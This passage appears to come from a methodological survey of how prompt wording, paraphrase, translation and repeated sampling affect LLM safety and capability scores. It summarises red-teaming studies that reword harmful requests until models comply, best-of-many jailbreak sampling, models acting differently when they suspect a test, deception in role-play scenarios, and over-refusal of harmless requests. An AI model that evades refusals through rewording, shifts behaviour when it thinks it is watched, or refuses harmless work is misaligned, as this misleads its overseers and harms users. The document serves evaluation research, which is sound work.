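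Zhang's findings support the sceptics' view that judging deserves more attention than it gets. But they undermine the idea that testers can fix the judge and ignore wording, because the judge's instructions can also be worded in different ways. Neither Zhang's study nor the AILuminate analysis shows how the tested models respond to reworded requests.

### How "half" and "under 3%" can both be right

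Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) report results in *Brittlebench* that seem to contradict Messing's 2.7%. They altered the questions in several widely used benchmarks without changing the correct answers. They introduced typos, split words, extra spaces and personas, put quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt, and had GPT-4o write paraphrases. For most open-weight models, differences between versions of the same question accounted for about half of the variance in whether answers were correct. For the commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, the share was over 25%.

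The researchers ran each version only once, so these shares include run-to-run noise. They therefore describe the shares as an upper bound on the effect of the changes.

Paraphrasing also accounted for little of the effect in most models. The most harmful typo or spacing change lowered the eight models' scores by between 6.5 and 9.4 points on average, and the most harmful padding lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 21.6 points. The most harmful paraphrase lowered scores by 1.2 points or less for seven of the models and by 5.7 for GPT-5. Hua and colleagues' objection may apply to some of the larger drops, because the multiple-choice tests required an answer letter, and a model may answer an oddly formatted prompt correctly but in the wrong form.

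The percentages also have different denominators, because Romanou and colleagues divide up the variance of single answers, while Messing's 2.7% is a share of the variance of an average. An example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model gets 64% of questions right under every wording, 4% wrong under every wording, and the other 32% right under half of the wordings. Its accuracy is 80%, so the variance of a single answer, scored 1 or 0, is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Each question in the 32% has a variance of 0.25 across wordings, and together they contribute 0.32 × 0.25 = 0.08, so wording accounts for half of the variance of single answers.

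On a test of 1,000 questions, however, most of these changes cancel out if they are independent, and the choice of wordings gives the overall score a standard deviation of only 0.9 points. If the tester averages over four wordings of every question, the variance due to wording falls from 0.08 to 0.02, while the variance due to differences between questions stays at 0.08. Wording then makes up a fifth of the variance of the average. Reducing that share to under 3% would also require milder changes, and Messing's reworded templates were much milder than typos and stray quotation marks.

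Averaging can also turn a small share of the variance into a large one. If templates shift the whole score with a standard deviation of 4 points, their variance is 0.0016, or about 1% of the variance of single answers in this example. Averaging over 1,000 questions under one template reduces the rest of the variance to 0.00016, so the template accounts for about 90% of the variance of the score. In Messing's AILuminate data, the interaction between wording and judge likewise makes up at most 1.2% of the variance in single ratings but 12.4% of the variance in the average.

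| Data | What the researchers changed | Variance of | Share due to wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Messing, AILuminate | The judge's instructions | The average safety score | Under 0.5%, plus 12.4% in combination with the judge |
| Messing, MMLU | The template sent to the tested models | The average accuracy | 2.7% |
| Romanou and colleagues | Typos, spacing, padding, added context and paraphrases | Single answers | About half for most open-weight models, over 25% for commercial ones |

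Shares of variance can change with the scale, even when the data are the same. When Messing refitted the AILuminate ratings on a log-odds scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, the share due to judges disagreeing about particular items rose from 44% to 87%. An effect in percentage points is easier to use than a share. If a release rule allows at most 5% harmful responses, a tester can compare a wording effect of half a point or ten points directly with the gap between the model's score and that limit.

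## The case for reporting extremes instead of averages

A release rule that allows at most 5% harmful responses sets a limit on an average. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request under nine wordings and fulfils it under a tenth. The average failure rate for this request is 10%, but a user who keeps rephrasing will eventually get the answer. If that answer helps someone build a weapon, the nine refusals hardly matter. Averages can also mislead capability testers, because a model that scores 10% by solving a task under one prompt out of ten is still able to solve it.

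Critics of averaging therefore think the measurement-error approach estimates the wrong quantity, however carefully it does so. A single harmful answer can do damage that no number of refusals will undo, which is a better reason for safety testers to look at worst-case exposure than the one Zhou and colleagues give. They argue that a refusal test has no answer key to average towards, but testers can average refusals without one.

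The case for reporting extremes gets stronger as a model handles more queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that safety tests contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If each of 100,000 requests has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one such reply is 63%.

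### Four target quantities

Suppose a tester sends a model ten requests, each in three wordings. The model gives harmful replies to requests 1 and 2 under wording A, to requests 2 and 3 under wording B, and to requests 2, 4 and 5 under wording C. The tester could report any of four quantities. The last row of the table instead treats the ten items as capability tasks and the same pattern as correct answers.

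| Target quantity | Definition | Value here | Decision it serves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score under one template | Share of items with a harmful reply under that template | 20% under A | Whether to launch a product that always uses that template |
| Average over a stated set of wordings | Mean of the rates under each wording | 23% | What to expect in ordinary use |
| Union rate | Share of items with a harmful reply under at least one wording | 50% | How exposed the model is to users who rephrase after a refusal |
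| Best case under elicitation | Highest score under any one prompt tried | 30% under C | Whether the model may have crossed a capability threshold |

People use "worst case" both for the union rate and for the rate under the worst single wording, which is 30% here. The union rate is higher because a user can choose a different wording for each request. The same distinction applies to capability. Someone who can check answers, for example by running a program, could try all three prompts on every task and solve 50% of them, while someone who can't would do better to pick prompt C and solve 30%.

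Mizrahi and colleagues also recommend different scores for different decisions. Developers building one template into an application should use the best template's score, and developers presenting a new model should use the average. For platforms with many uses, they multiply the best score by one minus the gap between the best score and the average. A model with a best score of 80% and an average of 60% gets 0.64, while one with 75% and 73% gets 0.74. This combined score suits someone choosing a reliable product, but it would be a poor measure of danger because it gives a model a lower score for showing a dangerous skill only occasionally.

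For ordinary tasks, *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) argues for reporting performance on the worst prompt as a lower bound on what users will experience. Llama-2-70B-chat, an older open model, scored 45 points lower on the worst prompts than on the best ones for equivalent queries. The study also found no reliable way to identify the worst prompt in advance, so testers have to run several.

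### How union rates grow

Suppose each wording produces harmful replies to 10% of requests. If the failures always fall on the same requests, the union rate is 10% for any number of wordings. If failures are independent across wordings, the chance that none of five wordings produces a harmful reply to a given request is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%, so the union rate is 41%. With twenty independent wordings, it is 88%.

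Real failures usually fall in between, because some requests are riskier than others. In the middle row of the next table, 80% of requests never produce a harmful reply, and the other 20% produce one half the time, whatever the wording.

| Where the failures fall | Average | Union, five wordings | Union, twenty wordings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always on the same 10% of requests | 10% | 10% | 10% |
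| At random within a risky 20% of requests | 10% | 19% | 20% |
| At random across all requests | 10% | 41% | 88% |

A union rate therefore means little unless the tester also states the number of wordings and how much their failures overlap. Zhou and colleagues checked the overlap in their data. The union rates for five forms were 12 to 28%, but would have been 26 to 58% if the failures had been independent.

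The average can stay the same while the union rate changes. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they repeatedly sent the same harmful prompts to older Llama models. As they raised the temperature, the success rate of a single attempt stayed near 20%, except at the highest settings. But the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose, because more prompts had a small chance of success instead of almost none.

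Judge errors also accumulate in a union rate. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of safe replies as harmful, at random, this adds at most one percentage point to an average. With twenty wordings, however, the judge will wrongly flag about 18% of requests whose replies are all safe. Missed harmful replies only partly offset these errors, because a request counts as unsafe if the judge catches even one of its harmful replies. Testers who report union rates therefore need a more accurate judge than those who report averages, or a second check of every flagged reply.

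### Why the best prompt looks better than it is

When a tester tries several prompts and reports the highest score, part of that score is usually luck. Suppose a model would get half of all possible questions right under any of 16 prompts. The tester tries each prompt on its own set of 100 questions, which gives each score a standard error of 5 percentage points. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, note that the largest of 16 independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The winning prompt will therefore score about 59% on average, although it is no better than the others.

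With 1,600 questions per prompt, the bias falls to about 2 points. Using the same questions for every prompt also helps, because an easy set of questions raises all the scores and doesn't affect which prompt scores highest.

Hu and Tang measured this bias in Qwen models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept each rewrite that scored better on a fixed set of items. The final score was higher than accuracy on separate questions by 13 to 20 points with 16 items in the set, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The models reused the same items for many rounds, so choosing once among a few prompts would usually cause less bias.

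The simplest remedy is to test the chosen prompt on new items, as Mizrahi and colleagues advise. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that the bias comes from using the same data to choose the prompt and to report its performance. It can arise even if the model learns nothing from those data. In Hu and Tang's loops, scoring the starting and current instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias from the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

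*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction that uses the available items more efficiently. The tester first freezes a shortlist of prompts, then repeatedly splits a separate set of items in two, using one part to set each prompt's weight and the other to supply the scores. The final estimate averages over the splits, and its interval allows for uncertainty in the choice of prompt. But in the main experiments, the weighting rule gives a prompt that scores 60% only about 11% more weight than one that scores 50%, so the result is close to an average over the shortlist. A tester who wants the best case would need a rule that favours the top prompt much more strongly.

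In a dangerous-capability test, an inflated score is at least the safer error. Someone with more time might also find a better prompt than the tester did. The highest score can therefore overestimate how well the model does on the prompt that produced it and still underestimate what the model can do.

### Who chooses the wordings, and how many

Adding a wording can raise a union rate or a best score but cannot lower it. A developer who tries three wordings will usually report a safer-looking model than one who tries thirty, and so has an incentive to stop at three. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison of two jailbreak methods with success rates of 89% and 31%. The 89% came from picking the most promising of 392 replies to each request, while the 31% came from a single reply. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 attempts will succeed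 98% of the time.

Testers can avoid this problem by agreeing on a set of wordings in advance and using it for every model. The union rate then allows a fair comparison, though only for that set. Zhou and colleagues say that their five forms are not a sample from any defined population of wordings, so their union rates don't show how many more failures a sixth form would reveal.

A fixed set also can't include wordings that someone later finds by searching for a particular model's weaknesses. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, object that such searches produce model-specific results that are hard to place on a common scale. They instead look for items that a model passes about half the time, and use nine reference models to estimate those items' difficulty. This gives a better scale for ranking models, but a developer deciding whether to release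 a model still needs to know how often it fails in use.

Testers can also report quantiles, which depend much less on the number of templates. The 95% quantile is the score that 95% of templates do not exceed. If scores follow a bell curve across templates with a standard deviation of 4 points, the highest score will on average be 4 points above the mean with four templates, 7 points with 16, and 10 points with 100. The 95% quantile is 6.6 points above the mean regardless of the number of templates, and running more of them only makes the estimate more precise.

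Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, estimated accuracy quantiles across 100 templates on MMLU with about as many evaluations as it takes to run two templates in full. Their method tests a small share of the template–question pairs, then fits a model that predicts the chance of a correct answer on the remaining pairs from how helpful the template is and how hard the question is. They suggest reading the 5% quantile as the performance an inexperienced user gets, the median as typical performance and the 95% quantile as what an expert prompt writer can achieve. These labels are loose, since an inexperienced user won't always use one of the worst templates. The method would also need further work to estimate union rates, because it assumes that a helpful template helps with every question, whereas a union rate depends on which requests fail under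 which wording.

Extremes also ignore how often people use each wording. A phrase that appears in one request in a thousand counts as much in a union rate as one that appears in half of them. Jones and colleagues warn that optimising prompts to find a failure can turn up cases too rare to occur in practice. Weighting each wording by its share of real use solves this problem for ordinary users, and the weighted rate still includes rare failures, which matter at scale. A phrase that appears in one request in a thousand adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the rate, but over ten million requests that could mean 10,000 harmful replies.

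Jones and colleagues instead use the volume of queries to decide how extreme a case to consider. They estimate each query's chance of producing a harmful reply, then forecast the highest chance among the queries expected in deployment. This is roughly the 99th percentile for 100 queries and the 99.99th for 10,000. To test this, they had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous substances, which gave them many ways of seeking the same information. They fitted a curve to the ten highest chances in a small sample and extended it to predict the highest chance in larger samples. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest chance among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

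These forecasts assume that deployment queries resemble the test queries. That is reasonable for ordinary users but not for people trying to defeat the model, who will look for rare wordings that work and share them. A union rate is therefore more informative about determined misuse than the usage-weighted rate that suits ordinary use.

### Repeating a single wording

Testers can also look for rare failures by sending exactly the same prompt many times. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, borrows the idea from engineers who stress electronic parts to make faults appear sooner. Broadwater sent each of about 90 prompts from 18 risk categories to four models, 100 times at temperature zero and fewer times at higher temperatures. A judge labelled every reply, and Broadwater estimated each model's failure rate per reply from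 the share of failures.

Two of the models looked almost equally safe in a short test with three replies per prompt. GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989 and Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978, where 1 is perfect. With 100 replies per prompt, their failure rates were 7.8% and 19.5%. These failures include incoherent replies and replies that avoid the request without clearly refusing it. The rates of harmful replies alone were 1.3% and 5.4%.

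Broadwater concludes that short tests can hide differences in reliability, but extra repeats probably don't explain this result. Sending a prompt more often makes the average more precise without systematically lowering it. Applying the short test's scoring rule to the labels from the 100 replies gives Gemma about 0.88 instead of 0.978. That gap is too large to be due to chance, so something else probably differed between the two tests.

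Repeated sampling shows whether a model never, occasionally or nearly always fails on a prompt, which a single reply can't show. In a shorter companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), Broadwater argues that what matters in deployment is how often a failure occurs, not whether it can occur.

Repeating one prompt measures only run-to-run noise. A model might always refuse *Write me a fake doctor's note* and always comply with *Make up a doctor's note for me*, and repeating the first request would never reveal the problem. Sending 100 paraphrases once each would reveal it, but the tester couldn't tell whether a particular failure came from the wording or from chance. To separate the two, the tester has to send several wordings several times each.

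## Whether a paraphrase still asks the same question

A comparison of several wordings measures the effect of wording only if they all mean the same thing. Someone who asks *How do I open a suitcase if I've forgotten the combination?* probably owns the suitcase. If the question ends with *if I don't know the combination?* instead, the suitcase could be anyone's. A model that helps the first person and replies to the second with "Whose suitcase is it?" has responded sensibly to two different questions, but a tester who took them for paraphrases would record an inconsistency.

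A few bad paraphrases can account for much of the apparent effect. Suppose a tester rewords 1,000 requests and 10% of the rewordings change the meaning. If those change the model's label half the time, and the other rewordings change it 4% of the time, the label will change on 8.6% of requests. The rewordings that changed the meaning account for 5 of those 8.6 points. An error bar based on these data would be too wide, and a union rate could rise because of a single bad rewording.

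### Ways to check the meaning

The easiest check uses a sentence encoder, a small model that turns each text into a list of numbers. Texts on similar subjects tend to get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists match. It is 1 when the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* relies on this check to build ParaGuard, its set of reworded prompts. The paper takes 2,000 prompts from three existing test sets and generates five variants of each, partly by swapping keywords for softer or harsher ones. It keeps a variant if its cosine similarity to the original is at least 0.60, its character overlap with the original is at most 90%, and its combined risk score from three automatic moderation tools is in the middle range.

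A threshold of 0.60 is permissive. *How do I get rid of the ants in my kitchen?* and *How do I massacre the ants in my kitchen?* ask for the same help in different tones. Changing *Is* to *Why is* in *Is a library a better use of the money than a swimming pool?* makes it a different question, because the new version assumes that the library is better. Each pair shares its subject and most of its words, so both pairs would probably pass, as would the two suitcase questions.

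The ParaGuard study describes no human review of the variants, and it labels one group of 436 prompts as similar on the surface but changed in meaning. Its measure of inconsistency compares each refused prompt with the five most similar accepted prompts in the whole set, which may not be variants of the same request. Some of the contradictions it counts may therefore be between different questions.

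Zhou and colleagues paraphrased requests by back-translation, translating each one into a distant language, such as Japanese or Finnish, and then back into English. They accepted the first result whose spelling was between 30% and 88% similar to the original's. These limits exclude near-copies and badly garbled sentences, but they don't measure meaning. A paraphrase within them can still use the wrong sense of an ambiguous word or lose the original's politeness or irony.

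Zhou and colleagues therefore also had a judge model rate whether each rewording kept the original intent. It rated 82 to 94% of them as doing so, depending on the type of rewording. A judge model can detect a changed purpose that an encoder would miss. But the same model also labelled the replies as safe or unsafe, so if it misread a request, both labels could be affected. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that ruling this out would require an independent judge.

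Human review can fail too. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) rewrote 371 role-play scenarios to make them look less like tests. They considered cosine similarity unreliable for checking the rewrites, so they had a model list the changes and then reviewed every rewrite by hand. Across six models, the rewrites cut deceptive replies by an average of 25 percentage points and raised refusals by 13.

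In the published example, however, the original prompt tells the model to play an employee who is spreading rumours about a co-worker, and a colleague asks whether one of the rumours is true. In the rewrite, a user who wants to damage the co-worker's reputation asks the model what to say. The model is now being asked for advice instead of playing a role, and it can reasonably refuse. This probably wasn't an isolated mistake, because the rewriting instructions called for turning the question into a direct request from the user.

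Testers can also include a control that deliberately reverses the meaning, such as asking which of the two projects the town should cancel instead of which it should build. A model that follows the meaning should name the other project. If it doesn't, its consistent answers to the paraphrases may only show that it ignores the question. Reversed pairs can also test a similarity filter, since a filter that accepts them as paraphrases can't detect even an opposite meaning. But this control catches only gross failures, and a model that responds correctly to "cancel" may still react to a change of tone that the tester didn't notice.

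### When one phrase decides the result

In Messing's MMLU study, the share of variance due to prompts depends heavily on whether a faulty fifth template counts as equivalent to the other four. The share was 2.7% with only those four, under which accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%. The fifth template, which was excluded, didn't ask for a letter. Including it and counting its cut-off replies as wrong would have raised the share to 70%. If the other sources of variance had stayed the same size, the prompt-related variance would have been about 84 times as large.

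Excluding the template seems right, because nobody who saw the truncated replies would accept it as a fair test of knowledge. But testers do make such mistakes, and one who had used only the faulty template would have had no other score to compare. The 2.7% measures the effect of choosing among sound templates, while the 70% shows how much one unnoticed mistake can distort a score. Repairing the faulty template is a better remedy than averaging.

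A change of meaning can be much harder to spot. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) studied whether models give up correct answers when a user objects. Eight models with up to 14 billion parameters answered trivia questions, received an objection and answered again. The objection expressed plain doubt, cited an authority, showed distress or appealed to what other people thought, and each of these four types had five wordings. With the wording from their earlier work, models appeared to abandon their answers without giving new ones in 0.9% of cases. With three of the other four wordings, the figure was 25 to 30%.

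Those versions had dropped an explicit request to reconsider. "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" asks the model to check its answer, while "That doesn't sound right to me" only expresses disagreement. Without the request, models often responded to the remark itself. For example, some models told that their friends disagreed replied that they had no friends. In a second round of grading, Aamir and Bin Adil found that 50% to 99% of the apparent abandonments, depending on the model, were replies of this kind. They had fixed the wordings before collecting data, so they kept them and counted these replies separately.

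The same paraphrases also corrected an earlier finding. With one sentence per type, distressed objections had seemed to make Llama 3.2 1B's correct answers far less stable than plain doubt did, but the difference disappeared with five sentences per type. Even imperfect paraphrases can show that a result depends on one sentence, as long as someone reads the replies before treating every change as instability.

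### Prompts that leave the model to guess

Some prompts produce scattered answers because they don't specify what the tester wants. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten minimal prompts with ten full instructions on each of three tasks. In the film-review task, a minimal prompt gives the review followed by an unfinished sentence such as *All in all, the film was*, without specifying that the model should add "positive" or "negative". A full instruction names the task and lists the permitted labels.

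The researchers tested three Llama models, each in a base version, which only continues text, and a version tuned to follow instructions. When they scored the base version of Llama 3.1 8B by the probabilities it gave to the answer options, full instructions raised its average accuracy on MMLU from 44% to 57% and cut the standard deviation across prompts from 14.4 points to 0.6. But for the base version of Llama 3.2 3B on film reviews, full instructions lowered accuracy from 83% to 78% and raised the standard deviation from 5.1 points to 11.9. Adding two solved examples per label reduced variation across prompts more consistently than instructions did.

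A small spread can also mean that the prompts consistently fail. When the researchers scored the text that base Llama 3.1 wrote about film reviews, nearly all the minimal prompts failed, with an average accuracy of 4% and a standard deviation of only 3.6 points. Full instructions raised the average to 73% and the standard deviation to 21 points.

The minimal prompts weren't all equivalent. One asks for feedback on the film and another for an emotional reaction, and the answers can differ because a viewer can love a film that makes them cry. Pecher and colleagues conclude that vague prompts are a primary driver of prompt sensitivity, but their results support the weaker claim that stating the task fully often, but not always, helps.

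Testers can easily apply this lesson to a template by stating the task, the answer format and any limit on length. It is harder to apply to the requests in a refusal test. Adding *It's my own suitcase* would probably make a model's replies steadier, but it would also make a doubtful request innocent. Real users often don't explain their purpose, so a refusal test needs some requests that leave it out. In a test of stated values, adding the town's size, budget and climate may produce a steadier answer, but only about that town.

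### Recognising a test

A rewording can keep the request intact and still change whether a model takes it for a test. This matters if models behave differently when they suspect a test. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, collected 500 replies from Qwen3-32B to each of 55 harmful prompts. The model refused 35% of the time when its written reasoning didn't mention a test, and 80% when the reasoning suggested the user was testing its safety.

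This is only a correlation, since the most alarming prompts may cause both suspicion and refusal. The researchers also inserted thoughts about testing into the model's reasoning, but their descriptions of the results conflict. In one place they say that thoughts of a safety test raised compliance, and in another that such thoughts went with more refusals, so the experiment doesn't settle what causes what.

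Paraphrasing a prompt can affect how well a model tells tests from real use. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 36 open models whether prompts came from tests or real use. When they replaced the prompts with neutral paraphrases, accuracy fell significantly for 13 of the models and rose for some others.

Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, used an editing model to remove phrases associated with tests from 200 prompts. Six small models had confidently classified these prompts as tests, and the edits changed their classifications in 48% of cases on average. Some classifications might have changed under any rewording, because the researchers chose prompts that the models had classified with unusual confidence. The edits were also meant to hide the test, unlike an ordinary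 paraphrase.

Layout may matter more than phrasing in whether a prompt looks like a test to a model. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell benchmark questions from ordinary chat using the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B. When another model rewrote ordinary user prompts in benchmark formats such as multiple choice, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting them in a formal academic tone, without changing the layout, had almost no effect. The probe classified none of the harmful requests in HarmBench and AdvBench as tests. Zhou and colleagues took their requests from those two sets, so this is mildly reassuring for their results. But Devbunova studied only one small model, and a probe can miss signals that the model uses.

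It is less clear that changes in recognition explain changes in behaviour. Nayan and colleagues also sent 35 models harmful requests with an added statement, either that the situation was real or that a grader would assess the reply. The first lowered average compliance from 18.0% to 12.2%, and the second lowered it to 13.2%. If suspicion of a test were the main influence, the two statements should have had opposite effects.

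Xiong and colleagues measured whether prompts were recognised as tests, as well as how the model behaved. Their rewrites raised the share of prompts that a probe classified as real use from 15% to 26%, so nearly three-quarters were still classified as tests. This increase is small compared with the 25-point fall in deception, which is probably due in large part to the rewrites changing the model's role from actor to adviser.

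If a paraphrase changes refusals by making a prompt look less like a test, the tester should prefer the paraphrase to an average of the two. Its more natural wording gives a better measurement of how the model behaves in use.

### Which wordings belong in the pool

Even if testers could check perfectly whether a paraphrase keeps the original meaning, they would still have to decide which wordings the score should cover. For templates, it can cover those that other competent testers might have used, as in Messing's framework. Nobody has a list of all such templates, but a tester could approximate one by asking several people to write templates independently.

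Testers could take paraphrases of the requests themselves from real users, but these would vary in meaning as well as wording, because people's wording depends on their purposes. The owner of a suitcase is more likely to write *I've forgotten the combination* than someone who has just stolen it. A tester who removed every difference in meaning would no longer have a realistic sample.

Many studies instead use the output of a paraphrasing model or translation tool, because it is cheap and easy to repeat. The pool of paraphrases then depends on the tool and the rules for accepting its output. Three of Zhou and colleagues' four types of rewording rely on the same machine-translation system, so they may share its tendencies. Raising ParaGuard's similarity threshold from 0.60 to 0.90 would remove many paraphrases that change the meaning, but also many natural ways of asking the same question.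 The estimated wording variance would probably fall for both reasons, and the new figure wouldn't show how much each had contributed.

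## How far refusal rates and other safety behaviour move

When testers reword a set of harmful requests, the overall refusal rate often moves by only a few points, even though the model changes its answer to many individual requests. Zhou and colleagues designed their study to separate these two effects. They took 370 harmful requests from two public test sets, covering physical harm, cyber abuse, fraud and violent crime. They gave five models each request in its original English and in four other forms: a back-translated paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question.

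A language model asked to reword a harmful request may refuse or tone it down, so the researchers made three of the forms with translation software and used a language model only for the indirect questions. They tested every model on the same texts at temperature zero.

A Claude model judged all 9,250 replies. As a check, one human annotator labelled 185 of them without seeing the judge's labels. The two agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.86 on whether a reply was unsafe and 0.91 on whether it was a refusal. Agreement on unsafe replies was 0.92 for English and slightly above 0.8 for Chinese and mixed-language text.

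### Steady totals and changing answers

The back-translated paraphrases changed the refusal rate by at most 2.4 points in any of the five models. The largest change under any form was in Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose refusal rate fell 12.8 points, from 71.4% to 58.6%. Judged by refusal rate alone, the model would seem less safe under that rewording, but its unsafe replies also fell, from 14.9% to 7.8%. At least a third of its replies under that form were therefore neither refusals nor useful for causing harm.

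The next table gives the rates of unsafe replies that Zhou and colleagues found. The last column comes from a separate test with 250 harmless requests.

| Model | Unsafe, original wording | Unsafe, worst single form | Unsafe under at least one of five forms | Harmless requests newly refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% | 6.0% |
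| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 18.0% |

Depending on the model, 5 to 13% of the 370 requests got a safe reply in the original wording but an unsafe one in at least one other form. The share of requests that got an unsafe reply in at least one form was 3.3 to 12.9 percentage points higher than the share in the worst single form, so a tester who used only that form would have missed some failures.

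Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, gave unsafe replies to 56 requests in the original wording and to the same number under each of two other forms. Yet 20 requests that got safe replies in the original wording got unsafe ones under at least one other form. Under the two forms with unchanged totals, any change from a safe reply to an unsafe one must have been offset by a change the other way on another request.

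Zhou and colleagues compared the original wording with each of the four other forms in all five models, for 20 comparisons. In the median comparison, 26 of the 370 requests (7%) changed between safe and unsafe, but the median change in the unsafe rate was only about one percentage point.

One would expect this if wording matters mainly for borderline requests. A model will refuse a blatantly harmful request however the user phrases it. With a borderline request, a small change in wording can change the answer, and whether it makes refusal more or less likely seems to depend on the particular combination of request and wording. If 26 requests flip and each is equally likely to flip towards refusal or towards compliance, the typical net change is about five requests, or 1.4 points.

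Some forms shifted responses mostly in one direction. The unsafe rate changed by more than four percentage points in seven of the 20 comparisons, and it fell in six of those. The biggest drop was for DeepSeek-V3, from 18.9% to 6.8% with indirect questions. According to the judge, this form lost the original intent most often, so part of the drop probably reflects milder requests. Six of the 20 changes were statistically significant, but the tests were weak. With 26 flips, a test would reliably detect an imbalance only if at least about 78% of the flips went the same way. The rewording may therefore have had modest effects in some comparisons where the totals looked steady.

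### What the 5 to 13% includes

These figures are higher than a tester should expect from ordinary rephrasing in English. Translation and language mixing aren't paraphrases in the narrow sense, although they are realistic variations for a product with users in China. The published results combine new failures from all four forms and don't give a separate figure for plain paraphrase.

Three of the forms share a translation tool, but the tool can't explain the whole effect, because the one form made without it alone exposed an extra 1.1 to 4.6% of requests in the three models for which Zhou and colleagues give the figure. Changes in meaning also explain little. When the researchers dropped the rewordings that the judge marked as having lost the intent, Gemini 2.5 Pro's union rate fell only from 27.8% to 25.9%, and the rates for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 didn't change.

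Judge error is harder to rule out. Zhou and colleagues had a second judge, GPT-4o, label 250 of the replies. One judge flagged 21 as unsafe and the other flagged 19, but they disagreed on 12 replies, so they flagged only 14 in common. Such disagreements may cancel out in the average unsafe rate, but they make the union rate less reliable.

The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. Newer ones may have fewer borderline requests, more consistent answers or both, and the study doesn't show how much the figures would change.

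### Flips with no rewording

If a model's answer changes when a request is reworded, the change is evidence about wording only if the model would have answered the same text consistently. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the original requests, no answers went from safe to unsafe, which puts the true rate of such changes below about 1%. But they ran this check only on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, not on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the most new failures.

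Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, got a very different result with four smaller open models (7 to 12 billion parameters). Larsen sent each of 876 harmful prompts 20 times without changing a word, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled the replies as refusals, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the prompts received more than one label.

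Some of those flips come from comparing different temperatures. With the temperature fixed at 1 and five replies per prompt, 13 to 24% of prompts still flipped. Even at temperature zero, 5 to 12% flipped.

Several differences between the studies could explain why Zhou and colleagues found none. Larsen used three labels, which leave more room for disagreement than two. When Larsen merged partial compliance with one of the other labels, the average flip rate over all 20 replies fell from 24.9% to 17.8% or 11.4%, depending on the label. Larsen's judge also ran at its default temperature and added noise. Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical replies at temperature zero for 154 prompts, but the judge labelled the replies inconsistently for nine of those prompts.

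The requests probably matter too. Larsen's set includes 112 requests about copyrighted material, and for about nine in ten of them, fewer than 16 of the 20 replies shared a label. Zhou and colleagues had no copyright category. Copyright requests also caused most of the problems when Zhang reworded a judge's instructions, so both the tested models and their judges seem to handle these requests inconsistently.

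Testers can easily mistake run-to-run noise for a wording effect. Suppose a model complies with a request one time in ten, whatever the wording. If a tester sends two wordings once each, the labels will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). This matters less at temperature zero. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the majority label of five in 98.7% of cases at temperature zero, compared with 90.3% at temperature 1.

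### Two further tests with harmful requests

In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) took 65 requests that GPT-4o had already refused and 66 that GPT-4.1 had refused, wrote 25 variations of each, and labelled the replies by hand. GPT-4o refused 95.6% of the variations and GPT-4.1 refused 94.7%. But GPT-4o answered at least one variation, fully or in part, for 27.7% of its requests, and GPT-4.1 did so for 31.8%.

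The lapses were concentrated in a minority of requests. GPT-4o's 71 lapses fell on 18 requests, or about four each. If every variation had been equally and independently likely to produce a lapse, about two-thirds of the requests would have had at least one. The type of content requested predicted lapses much better than the style of the variation did. GPT-4.1's lapse rate ranged from 0% for one type of content to 24% for another. This fits the idea that wording mostly affects borderline requests.

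The study probably overstates the effect of paraphrasing. Some variations asked for a different amount of detail or a more abstract answer, so a partial answer may have been a reasonable response to a milder request. Heverin sent each variation only once, so the results mix the effects of wording with run-to-run noise. Every original request had been refused, so any change had to be away from refusal.

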